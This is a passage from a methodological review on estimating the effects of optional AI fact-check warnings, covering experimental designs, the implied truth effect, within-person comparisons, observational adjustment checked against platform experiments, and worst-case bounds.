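The procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. After someone names a minimum, the researcher reveals a price drawn at random. If the price is at least as high as the minimum, the person views the content and receives the full price. Otherwise, they neither view it nor get paid. Suppose someone would view an ad for 60 cents or more. If they name 90 cents and the price is 75, they miss a payment they would have accepted. If they name 40 and the price is 50, they have to view the ad for less than they wanted. The figure they name never changes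 the price, so their best answer is the true one. The procedure is hard to understand, and Srinivasan screened out people who twice failed questions about how it worked.

The experiment, run in September 2025, recruited 883 Americans through the survey platform Prolific. Participants stated the lowest price, between 10 cents and $2, they would accept for watching a one-minute ad. The price offered was $1 for 99% of them and $2 for the rest, so the researchers could truthfully tell them that it was random and could reach $2. The 823 who accepted their price watched a randomly chosen video: an ad for gun control, an ad by the National Rifle Association against it, or a message about texting while driving.

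The ad against gun control lowered support for it by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.61), and by similar amounts among people with low, medium and high minimums. The ad for gun control had no detectable average effect on support, or on how high people ranked gun laws among five political issues. It did raise the ranking of gun laws by 0.33 places (0.01 to 0.66) among participants with the lowest minimums, while the estimate for those with the highest minimums was zero.

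Srinivasan concludes that the ad for gun control raises the issue's priority only among the people most willing to watch ads, but the evidence that the effect is limited to them is weak. The difference in effect between the groups with the lowest and highest minimum payments is also about 0.33 places, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the ad may have had the same effect on everyone. The payment question was also about ads in general, and someone happy to watch most ads might still skip one from the National Rifle Association.

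### Does the alternative decide who counts as a chooser?

Srinivasan argues that free-choice designs can reach opposite conclusions depending on what people get if they decline. For example, among 100 users, a warning might have no effect on the 30 who are keenest to read it or the 40 who are most reluctant, but lower belief by 12 points among the 30 in between. If users who decline see an entertaining post, only the keenest group opens the warning, so the average effect would be zero for choosers and about −5 points for decliners. If they see a dull waiting screen instead, the middle group opens the warning too, and the average effect would be −6 points for choosers and zero for decliners.

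Such a pattern is plausible. Srinivasan gives the example of a right-leaning article that Republicans already agree with, Democrats distrust and moderates find persuasive. The problem is less serious for a platform testing its own button in its own feed, because the test offers the same alternative its users will face. It is more serious for survey experiments, where the alternative to reading a fact check is usually moving on to the next question.

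Measuring each person's minimum payment avoids splitting people at a point that depends on the alternative. It also needs fewer participants, because everyone reveals a preference and then takes part in the random comparison. Let N be the number of participants and σ the spread of the outcome. If half the participants get a free choice and half of those choose the content, Srinivasan calculates that the standard error of each group's effect is

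2σ√(6/N)

When researchers instead sort participants into K equal groups by their minimum payment, it is

2σ√(K/N)

With two groups, the payment design therefore needs a third as many people for the same precision. This calculation assumes that the payment measures willingness perfectly, which it doesn't. In the experiment, people with higher minimums reported skipping more ads, but the link was modest.

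The payment design also excludes the most reluctant people. Sixty of the 883 participants wanted more than the price they were offered, so the rules required leaving them out. In a study of warnings, these would be the people most determined to decline, who would see a warning only if it were displayed by default. Many other users would open a warning without being paid. To distinguish among these users, a researcher would have to ask how much they would pay to see it.

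### Randomizing after the click

An evaluator who needs only the effect on choosers can let them identify themselves. The platform offers everyone the button, and each time someone clicks, a random draw decides whether the warning appears. In the 100-user example, 40 people click. Belief is 40% among those who then see the warning and 50% among those who don't:

40 − 50 = −10 points

Everyone in this comparison asked for the warning, and random assignment determined who saw it, so doubt, curiosity and trust in AI are about equally common in both groups. The experiment directly measures what choosers believe without the warning, which the platform's log does not record. The analyst doesn't have to divide by the take-up rate, and any effect of the button itself is the same in both groups.

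When few people click, this gives a much more precise estimate than randomizing the offer. With 10,000 users, if 40% click, the margin of error is about 3 points instead of 4.6. If 5% click, it is about 9 points instead of 37.

The design can include people who decline the warning if the platform still shows it to some of them. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, analyzes experiments in which people report the option they prefer before entering a lottery. Kaji proves, under a model of rational choice, that people do best to report their true favorite if doing so raises their chance of getting it, even slightly.

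Suppose the platform announces that people who ask for the warning have an 80% chance of seeing it and people who decline have a 20% chance:

| Answer | See the warning | Don't see it | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (40 users) | 32 users, 40% believe | 8 users, 50% believe | −10 points |
| No (60 users) | 12 users, 20% believe | 48 users, 25% believe | −5 points |
| Both combined | 44 users, 35% believe | 56 users, 29% believe | +6 points |

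The bottom row combines people who asked for the warning with people who didn't. This brings back selection bias, because most of the people who see the warning asked for it. The analyst first has to compare people who saw the warning with people who didn't among those who gave the same answer.

### What an empty result tells the user

Some users who click "check this claim" and get no result may assume that the AI found nothing wrong, while others may suspect that the claim was too dubious to verify. In the experiment with ChatGPT's fact checks, participants seemed to take an uncertain verdict as mild support for a headline, so an empty result could plausibly have an effect too.

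The experiment then compares the warning with an empty result rather than with no warning. If choosers' belief is 50% when they see neither and 40% after a warning, the warning lowers it by 10 points. The experiment would show a 15-point drop if the empty result raised belief to 55%, and a 5-point drop if it lowered belief to 45%.

A message that explains why a request went unanswered, without hinting at a verdict on the claim, would reduce this problem. If the platform announces the lottery, it can tell users that their request was not drawn, which gives them no information about the claim. But the lottery may discourage some people from clicking, and the results would then describe only those who still do.

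Another option is to show the warning to everyone who clicks, but delay it by a few minutes for a random half. During the delay, the platform records whether they share the post or asks whether they believe it. This works for immediate outcomes but cannot show whether the warning still has an effect a week later, because by then both groups have seen it. Some users will also leave or look the claim up elsewhere while they wait, and the analyst has to keep them in their randomly assigned group.

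### Is it acceptable to withhold a warning?

Withholding a warning from someone who asked for it is harder to justify than never offering one, because that person wants to know and may be about to act on the claim. Delaying a check on a football transfer does little harm, but delaying one on a drug dose or the location of a polling station could do a lot, so an evaluator should exclude claims like the last two from the experiment. Telling users that no check exists when the platform has one ready would be a lie. The platform can avoid it by telling them that warnings are assigned by lottery or that the check is delayed.

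Withholding warnings is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help. Grok's verdicts often differ from those of professional fact-checkers, so people who don't get an AI check may not always be worse off. Withholding is easiest to justify when a service lacks the capacity to answer every request. If it randomly chooses which requests to leave unanswered, it creates an experiment without reducing the total number of answers. Grok already leaves many requests unanswered, but those gaps are no substitute for random assignment, because the posts it skips may differ from the posts it answers.

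Knox and colleagues note that overriding people's preferences may be unethical in some studies. Forcing a warning on people who declined it raises a milder version of this objection. Some medical trials therefore give patients with strong preferences what they want and randomize only the rest. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) points out that such trials estimate the effect only for people with mild preferences. In a trial of warnings, the estimate would leave out the users who most want the warning and those who most want to avoid it.

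## Comparing each person with themselves

Most of the experiments described so far compare one group of people with another. An evaluator can instead compare different answers from the same person, which removes the influence of anything constant about that person, such as political views or general trust in AI. Researchers use the term *within-subject* comparison for three different designs. An evaluator can randomly choose which items carry a warning for each person, ask for a judgment before and after the warning, or compare the items a person chose to check with those they skipped. The third design has no random assignment and is still an opt-in comparison.

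### Randomizing which items carry a warning

*Open Platform Field Experiments* describes the usual version of this comparison. Participants in an online survey see a series of posts, some of which are randomly chosen to carry warnings, and say how accurate each post seems or how likely they would be to share it.

Suppose one user believes 60% of false headlines, another believes 20%, and warnings lower each figure by 10 percentage points. If the first user saw only headlines with warnings and the second saw only headlines without them, belief would be 50% with warnings and 20% without, and the warnings would seem to raise it by 30 points. If both users see warnings on a random half of their headlines, the first believes 50% with warnings and 60% without, and the second believes 10% with warnings and 20% without. The difference is −10 points for each of them. The half that carries warnings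 should also vary from person to person, so that every headline appears with a warning for some people and without one for others. Otherwise the headlines with warnings might be less believable to begin with.

The design also needs fewer participants, because differences between people no longer add noise to the result. Let m be the number of items each person judges, τ² the variance between people in how much they believe, and σ² the variance in one person's answers from item to item. If the warning affects everyone equally, an experiment that shows each person either all warnings or none needs

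1 + mτ²/σ²

times as many participants for the same precision. Suppose people judge 20 false headlines each and believe a quarter of them on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people. Then τ² is about 0.023, σ² is about 0.165, and the ratio is about 3.7. With 1,000 participants, randomizing the items gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Randomizing the people gives a margin of about 2.2.

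### The implied truth effect

These advantages hold only if a warning on one item does not affect how people judge the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that it can. When some false headlines carry warnings, people may assume that the others have passed a check, and believe them more.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. A control group saw no warnings, while the other group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six randomly chosen false headlines. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the other group, they averaged 0.187 with the warning and 0.229 without it. Within that group, ratings were 0.042 lower for headlines with the warning than for those without it, but compared with the control group, the warning lowered ratings by only 0.033.

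The second study used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw the "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines, and another group saw both that and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true ones.

| Group | Would share false headlines stamped "FALSE" | Would share false headlines with no stamp |
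|---|---|---|
| No stamps | not applicable | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, the two kinds of false headline differ by 20.1 points. The comparison with the first group splits this gap into two parts:

16.1 − 36.2 = (16.1 − 29.8) − (36.2 − 29.8) = −13.7 − 6.4 = −20.1

The stamp reduced sharing of the headlines that carried it by 13.7 points. The other 6.4 points in the within-person comparison come from people sharing the unstamped false headlines more, a harm that is included in the benefit. A platform would want to know the effect on all false headlines together. Three quarters of them carried the stamp, so that effect is 0.75 × (−13.7) + 0.25 × 6.4, or about −8.7 points, less than half of the within-person estimate.

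People who trust an unstamped headline more may be reasoning correctly. Participants in the second study learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Suppose the checkers examine 75 of 100 true headlines and 75 of 100 false ones, and make no mistakes. They stamp the 75 false ones, which leaves 100 true and 25 false headlines without a stamp, so an unstamped headline has an 80% chance of being true instead of 50%. If they had examined only 5% of the headlines, the chance would be about 51%. Adding "TRUE" stamps removes this reason to trust unstamped headlines more, because the unstamped headlines are then the 25 true and 25 false ones that nobody has checked.

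The experiment supports this. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% with both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps. Participants who saw both stamps shared unstamped false headlines slightly less than the control group did, so comparing headlines within that group now understates the effect on stamped headlines (13.2 points instead of 16.1).

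If both effects stayed the same size as with "FALSE" stamps alone, warnings would increase the total sharing of false headlines whenever they covered fewer than about 32% of them. This is a concern for platforms, which check only a small share of posts. But Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that, by the same reasoning, the effect on unlabeled posts should shrink when people know that checks are rare.

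### Other evidence that warnings affect unlabeled items

A similar experiment did not detect the effect but could not rule it out. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed participants six false and three true headlines, and in some groups labeled four of the false ones "Disputed" or "Rated false". Ratings of the unlabeled false headlines rose by 0.02 points with the "Disputed" label and 0.04 with "Rated false", on a scale from 1 to 4. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, but they also include the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first study, about 0.03 on the same scale.

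Labeling some items as AI-generated can also change how people judge the unlabeled ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which such labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more skeptical of true claims with labeled AI images. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) mentions an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which everyone saw the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. An experiment that mixes labeled and unlabeled items might therefore find an effect that would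 disappear if every item were labeled.

Warnings can also make people doubt items that don't carry one. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test whether the effects of fact-checking and similar measures spill over onto accurate information. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points. Such spillover makes a comparison between items with and without warnings understate the effect. If warnings lower belief by 10 points in the items that carry them and by 3 points in the rest, the comparison shows a drop of only 7.

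### Adding a group that sees no warnings

The most direct remedy is to randomly assign some people to see no warnings. Clayton and colleagues used this comparison for their main results. Without labels, 29% of responses rated the false headlines as accurate, compared with 19% under the "Disputed" label and 16% under "Rated false". These figures exclude the unlabeled headlines shown to the labeled groups. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw either no labels or labels on most of the false posts.

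The drawback is that the evaluator is again comparing different people and loses much of the gain in precision. Both comparisons are still worth making, because the gap between them estimates the spillover. An evaluator can also randomly vary the share of items that carry warnings, for example 10% for some people and 70% for others. If belief in unlabeled false items rises with that share, the warnings are affecting how people judge unlabeled items.

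Optional warnings have the same problem. If half of posts, chosen at random, carry a "check this claim" button, users may assume that posts without the button don't need checking.

### Asking before and after a warning

In a *before-and-after design*, a person judges a claim, sees a warning about it and judges it again. The person and the claim stay the same, so neither can explain a change in the answer. But the answer could also change without a warning, because time has passed or because the person has already been asked about the claim.

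One reason is that repetition makes claims seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes this tendency as robust across ages and kinds of content, including news headlines. The effect also depends on what people are asked when they first see a claim. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people later judged repeated headlines more accurate than new ones if they had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not if they had first rated how truthful they were. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that thinking about accuracy at the start also protected professional content moderators.

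A before-and-after study therefore needs a randomly assigned control group that judges the claim twice without seeing a warning. Suppose belief falls from 40% to 34% among people who see the warning, while repetition raises it from 40% to 43% in the control group. The effect of the warning is

(34 − 40) − (43 − 40) = −9 points

Without the control group, the evaluator would report −6. The GPT-5.1 chatbot experiments described earlier had no such group.

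The control group also corrects for *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose everyone's settled confidence in a claim is 50 out of 100, but each time they are asked, a random half answer 40 and the rest answer 60. If an evaluator shows the warning only to people who first answered 60, their average will fall to 50 the second time, even if they ignore the warning. Optional warnings can produce the opposite error. If people ask for a warning when they are unusually doubtful, their confidence will tend to recover afterwards, and the warning will seem to have raised it. The control group must be selected in the same way, so here it must consist of people who also asked for the warning but were randomly assigned not to receive it.

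### Problems that a control group does not solve

The first question can change how people respond to the warning. People who have just said that they believe a claim may stay close to that answer to appear consistent, or because it has become their starting point, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If a warning would have lowered confidence by 20 points but anchoring halves the change, the study will find a drop of 10. Subtracting the change in the control group does not correct this, because that group saw no warning whose effect anchoring could reduce.

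Asking about accuracy can also have some of the same effect as a warning, because drawing attention to accuracy reduces people's intentions to share false headlines, as *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* confirms. If a study asks about accuracy before it measures sharing, there is less false sharing left for the warning to prevent. Pennycook and colleagues set aside the sharing answers in their first study because participants had just rated each headline's accuracy.

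Finally, asking the same question before and after a warning makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Participants may then lower their rating because they think the researchers want them to. A control group that sees no warning doesn't get this hint. Clayton and colleagues cite research that found only limited and inconsistent evidence that participants in survey experiments change their answers to suit the researchers, so the problem may be small, but repeating the question gives participants more clues than most surveys do.

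An evaluator can measure the influence of the first question by leaving it out for a random half of the participants in both the warning and no-warning groups. If the warning lowers belief by 9 points among people who answered the question beforehand and by 15 among people who did not, the question reduced the warning's effect by 6 points. The 15-point figure is also closer to what would happen on a platform, where nobody asks users to rate a claim before they see a warning.

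### Clinicians who worked without AI and then with it

A related design compares each person's work on some cases without AI with their work on others with it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of nine hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

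Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, always in that order. The researchers randomized which patients each clinician saw, the order of the six AI cases, and which of two versions of the AI each clinician used. One version showed all of its predictions. The other withheld those that the researchers knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you."

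The main results concern 28 predictions on which the AI was nearly always wrong:

| | Without AI (cases 1–3) | All predictions shown (cases 4–9) | Wrong predictions withheld (cases 4–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The 12-point fall from 62% to 50% is a difference between early cases and later ones. Random selection makes it unlikely that the later patients were harder to diagnose, but the clinicians may have been more tired or less careful by then. No group judged all nine cases without AI, so the study cannot separate such changes from the effect of the AI. The 5-point difference between the two versions does not have this problem, because both groups used the AI at the same stage and were randomly assigned a version. However, the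 main analysis compares the versions with the cases without AI, not with each other.

This matters for the study's most surprising conclusion, that telling clinicians the AI has deferred makes them leave more patients untreated. The rate of missed treatment was almost the same in both AI groups, and it looks high only when compared with the first three cases. If clinicians had become less inclined to treat anyone as the survey went on, the rate would have risen in both groups. But unnecessary treatment should then have fallen, and it stayed at about 40% in the group with withheld predictions. The margins of error are wide, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

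If Jabbour and colleagues are right, the result resembles the implied truth effect. Clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but they may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have it. They may also have focused on the conditions with a visible prediction.

Having a random half of the clinicians use the AI first would separate its effect from the effect of order, as long as using it did not change how they judged later cases without it. Including a group that never used the AI would avoid that problem.

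### Comparing the items people checked with the ones they skipped

Platforms often have data on many choices by the same user, so an analyst may try to remove selection bias by comparing the claims a user checked with the claims the same user skipped. The usual method is to include *person fixed effects* in a regression, which in effect measures each answer against that person's own average. This removes bias from lasting differences between people, but not bias from the reasons a person checks one claim and skips another.

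Suppose a user opens checks on claims that they are 60% likely to believe and skips claims that they are 30% likely to believe. The warning lowers belief by 10 points, so the user believes 50% of the checked claims and 30% of the skipped ones:

50 − 30 = (50 − 60) + (60 − 30) = −10 + 30 = +20

The warning appears to raise belief by 20 points, even though every comparison is between two answers from the same person. If the user instead checks the 30% claims and skips the 60% ones, belief is 20% with the warning and 60% without it. The warning then appears to lower belief by 40 points, four times its true effect of 10 points.

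An analyst can also subtract each claim's average, in case some claims are more believable to everyone. That still leaves differences in how particular people see particular claims. Imagine two users and two claims. Without warnings, Ana is 60% likely to believe a claim about medicine and 30% likely to believe one about football, and for Ben it is the reverse. Each checks only the claim that seems more plausible to them:

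| | Medicine claim | Football claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% (checked) | 30% (skipped) | 40% |
| Ben | 30% (skipped) | 50% (checked) | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Both people and both claims have the same average, so subtracting those averages still leaves belief 20 points higher for the checked claims.

### Optional AI advice that became harder to get

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people played city managers and made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant program would receive. In each round, they made a first forecast, could receive advice, and then made a final forecast. The advice consisted of numbers the researchers prepared and attributed to a city AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

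In ten of the 32 rounds, participants always saw the city system's advice but had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's. The codes grew from four characters to ten, and then the limit fell from ten seconds to eight. Participants obtained the personal AI's advice in 50.7% of rounds with the easiest code and 19.6% with the hardest.

Every participant met the tasks and codes in the same order, so the code, the task and the participant's fatigue all changed together. The study randomized only which round in each pair described the personal AI as drawing on the participant's earlier rounds. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore describe the fall without attributing it to the longer codes. Participants tried to enter the ten-character code about equally often under both time limits (59 and 58 times out of 138), but succeeded 41 times with ten seconds and only 27 times with eight. At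 this last step, the shorter limit probably blocked people who still wanted the advice.

Comparing the forecasts made before and after advice has the problems of a before-and-after design. In the part of the experiment that included these ten rounds, the average error fell from 55.8 before the advice to 35.3 after it. No group made two forecasts without advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the task again. In other rounds, participants automatically saw advice from both AI systems. The weights in their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the city system's advice and 0.28 on the personal AI's. The weight on the first forecast could reflect anchoring or reasonable confidence in their own judgment.

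Comparing each participant's rounds with the personal AI's advice to their rounds without it would be an opt-in comparison. People may have sought the advice on tasks they found hard, and they obtained it only if they typed quickly enough. The comparison would also leave out 23 of the 69 participants, who have only one kind of round, because 20 never obtained the advice in those ten rounds and three always did.

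Randomizing the code length in each round would turn this into an encouragement design within each person. If easy codes led participants to obtain the advice in 50.7% of rounds and hard codes in 19.6%, the evaluator could divide the difference in forecast errors between easy-code and hard-code rounds by 0.311 to estimate the effect of the advice in the rounds where the code determined whether participants obtained it. The exclusion condition would fail if typing a long code used up participants' patience. It would also fail if advice in one round changed later forecasts, which is likely because participants learned the correct answer after each of these rounds and could see how good the advice had been.

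## What can be learned without random assignment

Sometimes an evaluator has only a log of who opened a warning and what they did next. The platform may have launched the warnings without an experiment, or may refuse to run one. The evaluator can still estimate the effect of the warnings, but only by making assumptions that they cannot confirm from the log.

### Adjusting for recorded differences

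The usual approach is to compare choosers with decliners who resemble them. Suppose the false claim in the 100-user example comes from a politician, and the platform knows which users follow her. Followers make up 32 of the 40 choosers but only 18 of the 60 decliners:

| | Choosers, who saw the warning | Decliners, who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 48% believe the claim | 60% believe it | −12 points |
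| Other users | 8% believe it | 10% believe it | −2 points |
| All users | 40% believe it | 25% believe it | +15 points |

The warning looks harmful in the bottom row only because most choosers are followers, who tend to believe the claim. Averaging the differences for followers and other users according to their shares among choosers gives the effect on choosers:

0.80 × (−12) + 0.20 × (−2) = −10 points

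Half of all users are followers, so the display effect is 0.50 × (−12) + 0.50 × (−2) = −7 points. Both answers are correct, and neither required an experiment.

Analysts make this adjustment in several ways. *Matching* pairs each chooser with a similar decliner. *Weighting* counts some decliners more heavily so that their group has the same mix of people as the choosers. *Regression* uses an equation to predict what each person would have believed. When there are many characteristics, analysts often match or weight people by their *propensity score*, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics opens the warning. In this example, the score is 64% for followers and 16% for other users.

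All these methods need the same assumption to recover the effect on choosers: among people with the same recorded characteristics, choosers and decliners would have believed the claim equally often without the warning. Statisticians call this *unconfoundedness* and write it as

Y(0) ⊥ D | X

The condition Y(0) ⊥ D | X means that, among people with the same recorded information (X), what a person would believe without the warning (Y(0)) is unrelated to whether they open it (D). For the display effect, the same must be true of what a person would believe with the warning (Y(1)).

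The analyst also needs some decliners who resemble each kind of chooser, and can check the log for them. But the log cannot show whether unconfoundedness holds, because it contains no followers who wanted the warning and didn't see it. If 40% of choosers, instead of 60%, would have believed the claim without the warning, then the warning raised their belief by 8 points, and the log would look the same. Henry and colleagues assumed unconfoundedness when they predicted how often French Facebook users would have shared claims without a fact check.

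### What platforms fail to record, and what they record too late

A user may doubt a claim after reading an odd figure in it, then press the button to check it. The platform logs the click but not the doubt. It may know the user's age, politics and past clicks, but these are the same for every post the user reads that day, so they cannot explain why the user checked one post and skipped the next. A pause before the click might indicate doubt, but it could equally indicate interest. Asking users about their doubts before they see the button would help, but the question itself could change what they do.

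Asking afterwards is worse, because the warning may have changed the answer. Suppose 40% of users have doubts about a claim without a warning and 70% have doubts with one. Either way, 10% of the doubters and 60% of the others believe the claim. Then 40% of all users believe it without the warning and 25% believe it with the warning, a drop of 15 points. But an analyst who compares only users with equal doubts finds no difference, even if the platform assigned the warning at random, because the warning works by creating doubt and the comparison holds doubt fixed.

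The same problem affects anything the warning could change, such as time spent on the page, comments read or a decision to report the post. The analyst should adjust only for characteristics recorded before users opted in or out.

### Adjustment compared with experiments on Facebook

Researchers can test adjustment where a platform has also run an experiment. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues did this in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), using 15 U.S. advertising campaigns on Facebook, each with 2 million to 140 million users. Facebook randomly assigned users to a group that could see a campaign's ads or a group that never saw them. Whether a user in the first group saw an ad depended on how often they visited, whether Facebook's software targeted them and what other advertisers bid. As in an offer design, the effect on users who saw an ad is the difference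 in outcomes between the two groups divided by the share of the first group who saw one.

The researchers then set aside the control group and tried to get the same answer by comparing users who had seen the ads with users who hadn't. They adjusted for age, gender, Facebook activity, census data and a score that Facebook used to find likely customers. The table shows the estimated increase in purchases for three campaigns, relative to what the users who saw the ads would have bought without them. The last column gives the range of estimates from five methods using all the data.

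| Campaign | Experiment | No adjustment | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | +73% | +316% | +37% to +100% |
| Study 9 | +2.4% | +4,074% | +1,306% to +1,724% |
| Study 15 | +2.4% | +126% | −14% to −12% |

Adjustment worked fairly well in Study 4, left a very large error in Study 9 and made a small gain look like a loss in Study 15. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. An analyst couldn't correct the estimates by lowering them all, because some were too high and others too low. The usual checks wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because after matching, the two groups looked much alike on the recorded characteristics in every campaign.

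Adjusting for differences between users remained unreliable even with more data and newer methods. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test on 663 Facebook experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about users and campaigns. Their better method, double machine learning, uses flexible models to predict both who sees an ad and who responds. It put the median increase in page views at 83%, compared with 29% in the experiments, and the median increase in purchases at 24%, compared with 5%. The adjusted estimates were still usually closer to the experimental results than the raw comparisons were.

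Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than the models. Each time an ad slot opens, Facebook runs an auction to decide which ad to show, using information that changes from moment to moment. Platforms typically don't keep this information for later analysis. A user's momentary doubt poses the same difficulty for studying warnings, except that the platform never had that information.

### When past behavior helped

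Adjustment did much better in Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They studied how much more likely Facebook users are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these friends' posts, so the researchers knew the answer: seeing the post made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link. They then replaced the experiment's control group with ordinary users who had not seen such a post, and adjusted for different sets of characteristics:

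| Adjusted for | Estimated increase in sharing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times as likely |
| Age and gender | 22 times |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20 times |
| All of these, plus past sharing of links from the same website | 8.8 times |
| All of these, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times |
| Experiment | 6.8 times |

Friends often like the same websites, so someone whose friend shares a link was already more likely to share it. Age and gender predict that taste poorly. The number of links the user had shared from the same website over the previous six months is a strong predictor, and adjusting for it removed most of the error. After adjustment for all the variables, the remaining difference from the experimental result could be due to chance.

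A platform studying whether warnings reduce sharing could likewise adjust for how often each user had shared similar claims before. It would rarely have a similar record of users' beliefs, because platforms don't routinely ask about them. Adjusting for past behavior also helps less when something is new. All of Eckles and Bakshy's adjusted estimates remained badly biased for websites that few people had shared before the study. A new kind of false claim, or a button launched last week, poses the same problem.

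### A Windows feature that users could turn on

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a Windows feature that users could turn on themselves, which is closer to opting in to warnings than seeing an ad or a friend's post on Facebook is. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on the new feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. In a separate sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% had the feature because their users had turned it on. The researchers adjusted for device type, region, manufacturer and patterns of use.

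Young and Dillon measured two outcomes, whose details Microsoft keeps secret. For the first, a general measure of device performance, all five adjustment methods gave estimates compatible with the experiment. For the second, the specific outcome that the feature was meant to change, even the best methods estimated a 54% fall in probability, compared with 43% in the experiment, and hardly improved on the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect that Microsoft's standard list of characteristics covers the main influences on general performance but misses something peculiar to the targeted outcome. A warning likewise targets one particular belief, which a platform's standard user data may predict poorly.

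The choice of model also mattered. For general performance, badly tuned machine-learning models did no better than the raw comparison.

The success with general performance is less secure than it looks. Devices that Microsoft had randomly given the feature were in use about 8% longer than devices without it, a gap that chance does not easily explain in samples of this size. The groups may have differed from the start, or the feature may have increased use and the researchers may have measured use after Microsoft switched the feature on. The paper says in one place that the measure covers earlier weeks and in another that it covers "the 2-week period". If the feature did increase use, adjusting for use would remove part of the feature's effect. Young and Dillon made the same adjustment to the experimental data, so the two estimates could agree and both be wrong.

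### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can work out every answer consistent with the log, without assuming that the recorded characteristics are sufficient. To do this, the evaluator fills in the missing percentages with their lowest and highest possible values, 0% and 100%. The economist Charles Manski introduced this approach to the study of causes in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the derivation for yes-or-no outcomes.

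In the 100-user example, 16 of the 40 choosers believe the claim after seeing the warning. If all 60 decliners also saw it, anywhere from none to all of them might believe the claim, so total belief with the warning is between 16% and 76%. Without the warning, 15 of the 60 decliners believe the claim. Anywhere from none to all 40 choosers might believe it too, so total belief without the warning is between 15% and 55%. The display effect therefore lies between

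16 − 55 = −39 points and 76 − 15 = +61 points

This range includes the true effect, −7 points, but also large benefits and large harms. For any yes-or-no outcome, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero, however many users the platform has. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that in 1953 the statistician William Cochran tried similar bounds for surveys with missing answers and abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful.

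They become more useful when the evaluator adds assumptions one at a time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one narrows the range, so that readers can see which assumption is responsible for the conclusion:

| Assumption | Display effect |
|---|---|
| None | −39 to +61 points |
| With or without the warning, choosers would believe the claim at least as often as decliners | −39 to +15 points |
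| The warning never makes anyone believe the claim | −39 to 0 points |
| Without any warning, 35% of users would believe the claim | −19 to +41 points |
| The warning never makes anyone believe the claim, and 35% would believe it without any warning | −19 to −4 points |

The assumption about choosers and decliners is an example of *monotone treatment selection*, which *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes along with other ways of narrowing the bounds. Under this assumption, the opt-in difference of +15 points is an upper limit on the warning's effect. But an evaluator who thinks that mainly doubters click might assume the opposite, that choosers would believe the claim no more often than decliners. The range would then run from +15 to +61 points, and the false assumption would lead the evaluator to conclude that a helpful warning does harm.

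*Monotone treatment response* is the assumption that a warning never makes anyone believe a false claim. It would be reasonable for a correct warning that people understand, but AI-generated warnings can be wrong or unclear. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's uncertain answers raised belief in two false headlines.

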